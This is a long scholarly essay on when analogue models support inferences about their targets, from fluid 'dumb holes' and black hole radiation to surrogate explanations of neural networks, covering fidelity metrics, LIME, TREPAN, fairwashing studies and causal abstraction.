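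Bartha describes an episode that shows what can happen without such a law. Hydrogen gas emits light at only a few visible frequencies. Around 1870 some physicists suspected that these frequencies, like those of a vibrating string, were all whole-number multiples of one lowest frequency. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney found that three of them were in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. They could therefore be the 20th, 27th and 32nd multiples of a single frequency, although hydrogen emits no light at many of the other multiples.

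The ratios were correct, but the vibrating string was the wrong model. In Johann Balmer's 1885 formula, the frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/n², where n is a whole number above 2. For n = 3, 4 and 6 this gives exactly 20 : 27 : 32. For n = 5 it gives 30.24 on the same scale, which is not a whole number, so the string model with Stoney's lowest frequency cannot produce that line, although it had matched the three known ones.

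Some targets fall between the pendulum and hydrogen in 1871, because scientists can observe them only in part. *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault, 2021) discusses experiments on rubidium atoms cooled to near absolute zero and held in a grid of laser light. One possible target is an array of tiny superconducting islands joined by weak links that pairs of electrons can cross. In both systems, particles hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when they share one. The particles spread through the whole grid and flow freely if hopping dominates, but stay put if repulsion does. The same mathematical model, the Bose–Hubbard model, describes both systems within certain limits, and the atoms are much easier to control and measure.

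Physicists can check part of the analogy directly. They can measure the array's electrical resistance as it cools, find where it switches from conducting freely to insulating, and compare the result with the model. Other behaviour, such as the quantum motion of small magnetic vortices, is much harder to observe in a superconductor. Evans and colleagues argue that three premises together support using the atoms to learn about this behaviour: quantum theory applies to the array at the relevant scales, the model agrees with the array where physicists have tested it, and there are theoretical reasons to expect the model to hold more widely.

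They describe the support as defeasible, meaning that later evidence could overturn it, and as weaker than what direct experiment would give. They also argue that the support would be much weaker without the measurements on the array. Quantum theory is a framework that permits many models, and researchers would then have only theory to guide their choice among them.

### The dispute over black holes

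Researchers cannot make even this partial check on a black hole. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off heat radiation. The radiation from the black holes astronomers can detect would be far too weak to pick out against the background radiation that fills the universe.

In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead of a black hole. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a flow a dumb hole, meaning a mute one. Under suitable conditions, the equation for sound in the fluid has the same form as the equation for light near a black hole, so Hawking's calculation also predicts faint radiation made of sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this effect in a cloud of ultracold atoms.

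Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that the theory behind the calculation probably no longer applies. The fluid version shares this known weakness, because the corresponding waves are shorter than the distance between molecules, where the fluid can't be treated as continuous.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that fluid experiments could nevertheless confirm Hawking's prediction. They appealed to universality, the idea that some behaviour does not depend on what a system is made of. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had calculated in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the unknown physics of very short waves makes almost no difference to the radiation, in black holes or in fluids. If several different fluids all produced the radiation, that would support the universality claim, which would in turn support the prediction about black holes.

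Crowther and colleagues reply that this argument begs the question, because it assumes that Hawking's model describes real black holes, and no experiment on a fluid tests that assumption. In their view, fluid experiments can support the claim that anything Hawking's model accurately describes will radiate, but not the claim that actual black holes radiate. They also object to relying on Unruh and Schützhold's calculation, because it assumes that a basic symmetry of relativity fails at very small scales, and experiments have made that unlikely.

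Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, defend a position between these two. They agree that the universality argument is weak, because nobody knows whether black holes meet the conditions in Unruh and Schützhold's calculation. But they think fluid experiments can provide some evidence through what the philosopher Mary Hesse called material analogy. For example, testing a drug on mice to learn about its effects on people relies on biological similarities between the two and doesn't require one set of equations for both.

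Hesse required that scientists be able to recognise the similarities without first accepting the conclusion. The similarities must also be causally relevant to the predicted effect, and no known difference may undermine the comparison. Nappo and Cangiotti argue that dumb holes meet these requirements. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable boundary that waves cannot cross outward and a maximum speed for those waves, and in both, physics at very small scales could interfere with the radiation. Physicists can recognise these similarities without assuming that Hawking's model is right. They also know for certain that the fluid equations fail at the scale of atoms. If the radiation appears anyway, such a failure does not have to destroy the effect, which is some reason to worry less about the corresponding failure in a black hole.

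Nappo and Cangiotti answer Crowther and colleagues with the example of Galileo, who inferred that the Moon has mountains because the patterns of light and dark on it resembled shadows on Earth. His argument was good evidence, though he could not check its assumption that light travels in straight lines on the Moon. The example shows that a conclusion about an inaccessible target can have some support. But Galileo was extending a rule that people had tested in a great many places to one more place, whereas the black hole argument extends a model to conditions in which nobody has tested anything similar. The comparison therefore does not show that the black hole argument has strong support. Nappo and Cangiotti themselves call the support limited and say that significant confirmation would need something like direct observation.

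### How much repeated experiments can add

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) uses probability theory to work out how much the fluid experiments could support Hawking's model of black holes. In its analysis, each successful experiment makes it more probable that the radiation is universal, meaning that physics at very short wavelengths has no significant effect on it. Universality in turn makes it more probable that Hawking's model describes black holes.

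They find that the shared form of the equations provides no confirmation by itself. If a physicist sees no connection between the assumptions behind the fluid model and those behind the black hole model, a successful fluid experiment does not change the probability of M, because the experiment can support M only through X.

This also limits how much support there can be. If x is the probability of X before any experiments, m₁ the probability of M if X is true, and m₀ the probability of M if X is false, then the most that any number of experiments can add to the probability of M is

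(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀).

The reason is that the experiments can at best make X certain, and M then has probability m₁. For example, let x = 0.6, m₁ = 0.9 and m₀ = 0.1. The probability of M starts at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and it can never rise above 0.9. Suppose that a success is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false, which is a ratio that Dardashti and colleagues use. Successes in different kinds of fluid then raise the probability of M as follows:

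| Successful experiments | Probability of M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Most of the gain comes from the first three or four experiments. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that even a very large and varied set of them would not settle whether black holes radiate.

Bartha uses two coins to show where the gain comes from. Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails in each. They then take one box away. If the coin from the remaining box is tossed and lands heads, the missing coin is more likely to favour heads too. The probability rises from 50% to 75% if the biased coins land on their favoured side three times in four and the hidden toss was fair. It rises only because the same hidden toss determined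 what went into both boxes. If two people had filled the boxes independently, tossing one coin would provide no evidence about the other. In the black hole case, the assumption that X bears on both fluids and black holes links the two systems as the hidden toss links the boxes, and Crowther and colleagues doubt this assumption.

The three camps therefore agree that linking a fluid to a black hole takes more than matching equations, but they disagree about what could provide the link. Someone who has fitted a surrogate to a network's outputs does not even have matching equations.

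### Conditions for an inference

These cases suggest four conditions that an analogue has to meet before a result on the source supports a claim about the target:

1. **A stated correspondence of quantities.** Someone has to say which quantity in the source stands for which quantity in the target, and on what scale. For the fast circuit, one millicoulomb stands for one metre. The ocean simulator fails here if someone reads its "viscosity" as the viscosity of water.
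2. **Agreement checked on known cases.** The converted readings have to match measurements on the target. Physicists have done this for part of the superconducting array's behaviour, but they cannot do it for a black hole's radiation.
3. **A reason to expect agreement beyond those cases.** This may be a law that covers both systems, or relevant similarities of the kind that Hesse described. Stoney's three frequencies agreed with the string model, but he had no independent reason to think that hydrogen vibrates like a string.
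4. **A stated range.** The claim has to say where the agreement should hold. The fitted simulator of the machine is off by less than 0.1 for efforts up to 4, but at an effort of 8 it predicts 4.53 units of work when the real figure is 3.71.

An analogue may meet the conditions for one claim and fail them for another. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the fitted simulator can be used to predict the machine's output within its range, but not to infer the machine's efficiency, because nobody has checked θ against a separate measurement of efficiency. Likewise, a claim about a network's mechanism requires matching the surrogate's internal quantities to the network's and checking that these agree too.

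Medical researchers have calibrated the internal mechanism of an analogue, the mouse, to study spinal muscular atrophy, a human disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. The disease results from mutations in a gene called SMN1, and its severity depends on how much a backup gene, SMN2, can compensate. Bartha explains that mice have only one such gene. A mouse with one working copy stays healthy, and one with none dies before birth, so no mouse develops the disease naturally. Researchers therefore deleted one copy of the gene in mice and altered the other to resemble human SMN2. These mice develop the disease, and work on them has helped to produce treatments for people. The researchers could make these mice only because they could examine the genes of both species and see where the mechanisms differed.

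Someone studying a neural network faces a similar problem but is much better placed than someone studying a black hole, because they can intervene on the network's activations. The loan auditor's tree might split applicants by whether their income is above $40,000. With access to the network, a researcher can look for an activation that carries this information, change it, and check whether the score changes as the tree predicts. If it does not, the proposed correspondence between the activation and the tree's split is wrong, even if the tree's outputs closely match the network's.

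## Fidelity to a network's outputs

Most people who fit a surrogate to a neural network judge it by its fidelity to the network's outputs and never look for matching quantities inside the network. A high fidelity score is good evidence that the surrogate matches the network on inputs like those in the test. But the score is an average, so it provides little evidence about rare cases and unfamiliar inputs. A company can also choose a surrogate that scores well and still misleads.

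### Measuring agreement

For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs that the surrogate and the network put in the same class. If a decision tree and a network make the same decision about 940 of 1,000 loan applicants, the tree's fidelity is 94%.

When the network outputs a number, people usually report how much of the variance in its outputs the surrogate explains. If f(x) is the network's output for input x and g(x) is the surrogate's, this is

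R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

Suppose the network scores four applicants 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the surrogate scores them 2, 2, 3 and 5. The average squared difference is 0.5 and the variance of the network's scores is 3.5, so R² is 0.86. A surrogate that always gave the network's average score would have an R² of 0, and a worse one would have a negative R².

The share of matching decisions has no such built-in comparison. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compares a surrogate's error with that of a stated reference, such as a constant prediction, which shows whether the surrogate does any better than the reference.

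How faithful a surrogate appears can also depend on the measure. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) studied a network that uses hospital discharge notes to predict a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. They fitted one linear model per code to the network's probabilities. Given one note to which the network assigns a code and one to which it does not, the surrogate scores the first higher about 98% of the time, on average across codes. But when the researchers counted every surrogate output above 0.5 as an assigned code, the surrogate's codes matched the network's with an F1 score of only 0.42 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra codes). So the surrogate ranks notes for each code much as the network does, but that cutoff gives a rather different list of codes.

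### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is supposed to match the network on all its usual inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an early method that builds such a surrogate by extracting a decision tree from a network.

TREPAN replaces the correct label of each training example with the network's output, then grows a decision tree from the top down. At each node, it chooses the question that best separates the classes the network assigned. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples lower in the tree because each question divides the remaining ones. TREPAN avoids this by generating random inputs that would reach the current node and using the network to label them. In the experiments, it always had at least 1,000 examples before choosing a question. A question can take the form "are at least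 two of these three conditions true?", which lets a small tree express a fairly complicated rule.

To decide which part of the tree to extend next, TREPAN calculates

priority = (share of inputs that reach this point) × (1 − fidelity at this point).

If 30% of inputs reach one point in the tree and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, that point's priority is 0.03. If 4% reach another point and the tree agrees with the network on 60% of them, its priority is 0.016. TREPAN therefore extends the tree at the first point, although the tree disagrees with the network at a higher rate at the second. This is the right choice for raising average fidelity.

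Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, using small networks with at most 40 hidden neurons, and limited each tree to 15 questions. On examples held back from training, fidelity ranged from 85.7%, for recognising a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9%, for a task based on votes in Congress. The trees also predicted the real labels more accurately than trees that standard programs grew directly from the data. In the heart disease task, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% and 74.6% for trees from two standard programs. The networks were right 84.5% of the time.

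LIME's linear models, by contrast, are local surrogates, each fitted around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. If x is the original input and z an altered version, the linear model minimises the total of

w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

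Here D(x, z) is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. An altered input has a weight of 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at distance 2σ. LIME also limits the number of features in the linear model so that a person can read it.

An artificial example shows why someone might prefer a local surrogate. Suppose a network's output is the square of its single input, x, and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The best-fitting straight line, 10x − 16.7, has an R² of 0.94. Its slope is 10 everywhere, but the network's output rises at a rate of 2 per unit around x = 1 and 18 per unit around x = 9. A local linear model fitted around either point gets the slope there right, but it holds only near that point.

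Local surrogates can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier (not a neural network) that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This is good reason to doubt that the classifier would work on messages from elsewhere, even without knowing how it combined the words.

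### Averages and rare cases

Suppose a loan network rejects every applicant who has changed address three times in a year, whatever their finances. The rule applies to 50 of 10,000 test applicants, all of whom would otherwise get a loan. A decision tree lacks the rule but matches the network on everyone else. Its fidelity is

0.995 × 100% + 0.005 × 0% = 99.5%.

The tree is wrong about every applicant to whom the rule applies, and an auditor who reads it will not learn that the rule exists. A second tree might include the rule but make 100 scattered mistakes on borderline cases. Its fidelity would be 99.0%, so someone choosing by fidelity would pick the first tree, even though it is less informative.

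TREPAN would give the missing rule a priority of only 0.005, and could easily reach its limit of 15 questions before adding it. A test on 100 randomly chosen applicants might not reveal the rule either, because there is about a 61% chance that none of them would trigger it.

The same arithmetic affects local surrogates, as Burger found with a network trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. He chose 50 inputs for which the network gave each group a probability close to 0.5. Around each input, he fitted a simple surrogate to the network's outputs on 3,000 randomly shifted points, then tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the input he wanted to explain. Only about 4% of the shifted points land that close, so they barely affect the overall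 score. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogate removed 74% of the error across the neighbourhood but only 26% near the input.

Burger's surrogates weighted every shifted point equally, unlike LIME's, and inputs on the network's decision boundary are probably hard cases. Even so, a "local" score can mostly reflect points that are not very close to the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) addresses this by sampling from a ball around the input and fitting a curved model instead of a linear one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases that the surrogate fits acceptably and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

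Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against explaining black boxes after the fact, objects that nobody can trust an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that one can measure faithfulness and, for a single important decision, simply check whether the surrogate and the network agree. This check would catch the tree's mistake about any of the 50 applicants. But if both models reject someone, the tree may still give low income as the reason when the network would have rejected them at any income.

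### Matching the network and matching the world

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether linear surrogates with high fidelity have learned whatever makes the network good at its task. He defines a network's linearity score as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear model fitted to them. The score measures how closely the network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs, whether or not the data follow a linear pattern.

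As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy points from the curve x·sin(x). The network explained 98% of the variance in the data, while its linearity score was about zero, as expected for a wavy curve.

He then trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so a linear surrogate could reproduce its predictions quite closely. Eshbaugh compared three models against the real costs:

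| Model | R² against real costs |
|---|---|
| neural network | 0.87 |
| linear model fitted to the real costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The linear surrogate predicted real costs worse than the network did, and worse than an ordinary linear model built without the network. Eshbaugh attributes the gap between the surrogate and the network to behaviour that a linear model cannot represent. The surrogate misses 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, which may be small but can include what the network learned beyond a linear trend. This doesn't explain why the surrogate also did worse than the other linear model, which has the same limitation. A likely reason is that the surrogate copied the network's errors along with its successes.

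The result does not make the surrogate a worse description of the network's outputs. If a network overestimates the costs of older patients, a good surrogate should overestimate them too. Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the network's outputs, so checking how well it predicts actual costs requires a separate test against real outcomes. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the surrogates did better on real labels than models trained directly on the data, but in Eshbaugh's insurance test the surrogate did worse. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from the fidelity scores alone.

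Eshbaugh's third test used California house prices. He trained a network and its surrogate on the middle 80% of the data by income, then tested them on similar homes and on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Homes tested | Fidelity (R² against the network) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| lowest tenth | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
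| highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell by more than half, so the score on familiar inputs did not hold for unfamiliar ones. In the highest tenth, fidelity stayed the same, but the network's accuracy fell far, to below the surrogate's. Someone monitoring only fidelity would have missed this drop in the expensive districts.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how simplified models fare on new kinds of input. The researchers simplified one step inside a trained network and left the rest unchanged, rather than fitting a surrogate to the network's outputs. The results are therefore indirect evidence about surrogates such as decision trees or student networks. They are still informative, because a proxy that shares most of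 its parts with the network seems more likely to behave like it on new kinds of input.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets. There were 20 types of bracket, and at most ten could be open at once. In a sequence such as ( [ ] { }, the next closing bracket has to be round, because only the round bracket is still open. The researchers tested whether the networks chose the right type when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

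The networks seemed to solve the task in two steps. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is. The second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does so by attention, in which the current position has a list of numbers called a query and each position it can draw on has a list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the layer gives to that position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways:

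- **Fewer dimensions.** Each query and key has 32 numbers. The researchers found the directions along which these lists varied most in 1,000 training sequences, and discarded everything outside the first few directions.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the queries and keys from the same sequences into groups, and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **All-or-nothing attention.** They gave all the weight to the best-matching position, instead of spreading it over several. This needed no data.

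They first compared the proxies with the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with other bracket types. A proxy with only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost every time, so the other 28 dimensions seemed not to matter for these sequences.

The original network still got nearly everything right on patterns that had not appeared in training, but the four-dimensional proxy often disagreed with it, and the clustered proxy also became less faithful. The gap also appeared when the researchers tested short unfamiliar sequences separately. This matters because the familiar sequences were much shorter on average than the training sequences, so length might otherwise have explained the gap.

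On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original network chose the right bracket about 75% of the time. A proxy reduced to eight dimensions made similar mistakes to the original at depths seen in training, but it failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The reduced proxies seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, which was enough for the familiar sequences, but lost some of the detail that separates one depth from another.

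The proxy with all-or-nothing attention made the opposite error. It closely matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but was slightly more accurate at greater depths. The original sometimes gave the most weight to the correct bracket but spread enough over other positions to get the answer wrong. The proxy avoided these mistakes because it put all its weight on one position. An engineer who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting, even though the proxy had passed one test on unfamiliar inputs.

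Friedman and colleagues repeated the dimension test on larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each. These were trained to predict the next character in Java code with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only cases the original model got right. Predictions stayed the same more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

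The gap between languages depended on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the code. For these repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. This head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. An average over all characters would mostly reflect easier predictions and so understate how badly the proxy reproduced this operation.

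These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the gaps may differ in size in large language models. But the results show that a surrogate can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still differ substantially from it on others, in either direction.

### Surrogates that mislead by design

The surrogate errors described so far were accidental, but a company that has to explain its decisions may have a reason to prefer some errors to others. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced that term for presenting an unfair model as fair, and showed how to do it with a surrogate.

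They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose a network considers 500 men and 500 women for loans, and approves 150 men and 85 women. The rates are 30% and 17%, so the unfairness is 0.13. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves 65 more women, has an unfairness of zero. It disagrees with the network about only 65 of 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 93.5%.

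Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for short lists of if-then rules with high fidelity and low unfairness. They tested it on census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13, and LaundryML found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. On data about reoffending, the model's unfairness was 0.17. The best list had an unfairness of 0.08 but a fidelity of only 74.8%. The main experiments used random forests, which combine many decision trees, but the method also worked on a neural network.

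Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a surrogate can mislead even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, a model has a permitted input and a prohibited one, such as race, that are always equal in the population. The model's output depends only on the prohibited input. A surrogate that applies the same rule to the permitted input matches the model's output for every person, but anyone who reads it will conclude that the model ignores the prohibited input. Real features are rarely equal, but a combination of permitted ones, such as postcode and income, may predict a prohibited one quite well.

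To test how people respond, they also built a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail. They designed it to use race and gender but not earlier time in jail or missed court dates, which law students considered relevant. The model was a set of readable rules, so that some participants could judge it directly. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

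| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are very large. The three surrogates had almost the same fidelity. Participants cared about whether race and gender appeared in the rules, which is a claim about how the model reaches its decisions, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations were only correlational.

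Later work found that these surrogates are hard to detect. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted surrogates to four types of model, including deep neural networks, on four datasets. The surrogates had less than half the unfairness of the original models, yet their fidelity exceeded 90% on three datasets and 81% on the fourth. In most cases, their fidelity and unfairness hardly changed on people the company did not know about when choosing the surrogate, so testing on new people would usually not expose them. Surrogates could also match models they were not made for. One with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model.

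The researchers suggest checking how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a company could have picked one of the fairest, so the fairness of the surrogate it presents is weak evidence about the network.

### Would wider testing solve the problem?

Wider testing catches many of the errors described above, if the tester knows where to look. One could argue that the tests were too narrow, and that a surrogate would deserve trust if it kept its fidelity across enough groups, regions and unusual inputs.

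In the loan example with 65 extra approvals, the overall fidelity of 93.5% combines a fidelity of 100% for men and 87% for women. Comparing the two groups reveals the problem, whereas testing another thousand people and taking the average would not. But Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that an honest but imperfect surrogate will also fit some groups better than others, and that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely. They favour rules about how companies produce explanations over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards.

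Comparing groups would not expose Lakkaraju and Bastani's perfect surrogate, because it makes exactly the same decisions as the model. Its approval rates would also be as unequal as the model's, so it hides the use of race but not the effect. To expose it, an auditor has to construct an input on which the two features differ and see which one determines the model's decision. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the bail model interactively, including how it treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

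Many invented inputs describe people who could not exist. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the altered records were impossible, with features such as negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A score that includes many such records will count the surrogate's disagreements with the network about impossible people, even though these may not matter. A dishonest company can also exploit the difference between real and invented inputs. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work in which models discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME generates, so LIME's explanations looked unbiased.

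All of these tests depend on the auditor querying the system that makes the real decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, for a standard model of an audit, that fairwashing is undetectable without an external reference, and proposes adding a second, trusted source of data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers to compare with the platform's responses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes the contest between companies and auditors as an arms race.

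If an auditor doesn't know which inputs might reveal a disagreement between a surrogate and a network, the number of tests limits what the auditor can establish. If the two agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs. For a system that makes ten million decisions a year, this still allows up to 3,000 disagreements. The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover next year's applicants if they differ from this year's, or someone who deliberately searches for an input that triggers an unusual rule. As with Moore's counters, a longer test rules out more alternatives, but it cannot rule out those that differ only on inputs beyond the test.

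Disagreements are also easier to find than to fix. Friedman and colleagues expect that choosing the dimensions and clusters using more varied data would help in some cases, such as clusters based on deeper nesting. But a method that keeps only the largest variations in the network's activations would still discard a feature that accounts for little of that variation, even if the feature matters for unusual inputs. More varied data would not improve all-or-nothing attention either, because the researchers did not fit it to data.

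A surrogate fitted to outputs faces a similar limit because it has to stay simple. A straight line cannot follow both the flat and the steep parts of a curve, and a tree with 15 questions cannot include every rare rule. Adding difficult inputs to the fitting data may improve the surrogate on those inputs but worsen it on others. A larger surrogate might avoid this, but it would be harder to read. Müller and colleagues, who claim only agreement with observations, also face this trade-off whenever they revise a surrogate.

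Wider testing therefore gives more reason to trust a surrogate's predictions. The most informative tests target particular groups or use inputs in which features that usually occur together appear apart. Claims about how the network works need a different kind of evidence, because two systems can produce identical outputs by different methods, as the two sorting programs do.

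## What it means to share a mechanism

We can tell that bubble sort and merge sort work differently by comparing their written steps. Telling whether a decision tree and a network, or a student model and its teacher, work the same way is harder because they are built from different parts. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use causal abstraction to decide. By this standard, a simple model describes a network's mechanism if matching changes to their internal quantities have matching effects.

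### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory. Let N be the network and H the simpler model. An alignment map assigns a group of N's neurons to each variable of H, along with a rule that converts the group's activations into a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and the map may leave some neurons out. Write τ for the whole map. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

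τ(N run on x with i) = H run on τ(x) with τ(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simpler model. In mathematical terms, the diagram of the two routes commutes. The equation resembles the one for black-box isomorphism, but it covers interventions as well as inputs, and the translation may discard detail. If H has no variables between its input and its output, only the outputs can be compared. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat LIME's fidelity as a special case of causal abstraction.

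The map usually gives values only for activations that some input produces, so researchers test it with interchange interventions, which causal distillation also uses for training. They copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), make the corresponding swap in H, and check whether the outputs match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do.

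For example, take four bits p, q, r and s, and ask whether "p = q" and "r = s" are both true or both false. A "pairs" algorithm computes p = q and r = s, then compares the two results. A "crossed" algorithm computes p = r and q = s, and compares those. The algorithms agree on all 16 inputs, because each returns "true" exactly when the number of 1s is even. Now take this small network, which returns "true" when its output is positive:

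a = max(0, p − q), b = max(0, q − p), c = max(0, r − s), d = max(0, s − r)

e = max(0, a + b − c − d), f = max(0, c + d − a − b)

output = 0.5 − e − f

We can align the variable "p = q" with neurons a and b, so that it is true when both are zero, and align "r = s" with c and d in the same way. The last column of the table shows the base run after an experimenter copies the values of a and b into it from the source run.

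| | Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| c, d | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| e, f | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| network | −0.5 (false) | −0.5 (false) | 0.5 (true) |
| pairs algorithm | false | false | true |
| crossed algorithm | false | false | false |

The pairs algorithm correctly predicts the effect of this swap and every other. The crossed algorithm wrongly predicts that this swap changes nothing, because p = r is false in both runs. No other alignment would make all its predictions correct, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 put all six neurons in the same state, although p = r only for the first. Copying neurons from either run therefore has the same effect, but the crossed algorithm predicts opposite effects.

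A failed swap can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong map. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x and y". Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y and h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y,

and it returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only when x and y are both 1. Suppose that h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then give "true", but it gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false. The swap fails because each neuron mixes x and y. Rotating the coordinates by 20° separates them again, and with the rotated coordinates every swap works.

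Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find such a rotation. They trained a network on a version of the pairs task with objects instead of bits, and found a rotation that gave the pairs algorithm an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Finding one algorithm that fits doesn't rule out others. With large language models, researchers in practice aim for an approximate match, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

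A human-readable surrogate may itself serve as H. Two networks, such as a student and its teacher, share a mechanism when one algorithm with stated intermediate steps is a causal abstraction of both.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs after a swap without directly checking the internal steps. They require each step of the proposed algorithm to match the network's state at that point, both when the step starts from the network's own previous state and when the algorithm has run from the beginning. The network must also produce the same output when researchers replace its steps with the algorithm's. Running the algorithm from the beginning matters because errors can build up. If ten steps are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the full algorithm may be wrong on as many as 10%.

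### Exact equality with different steps

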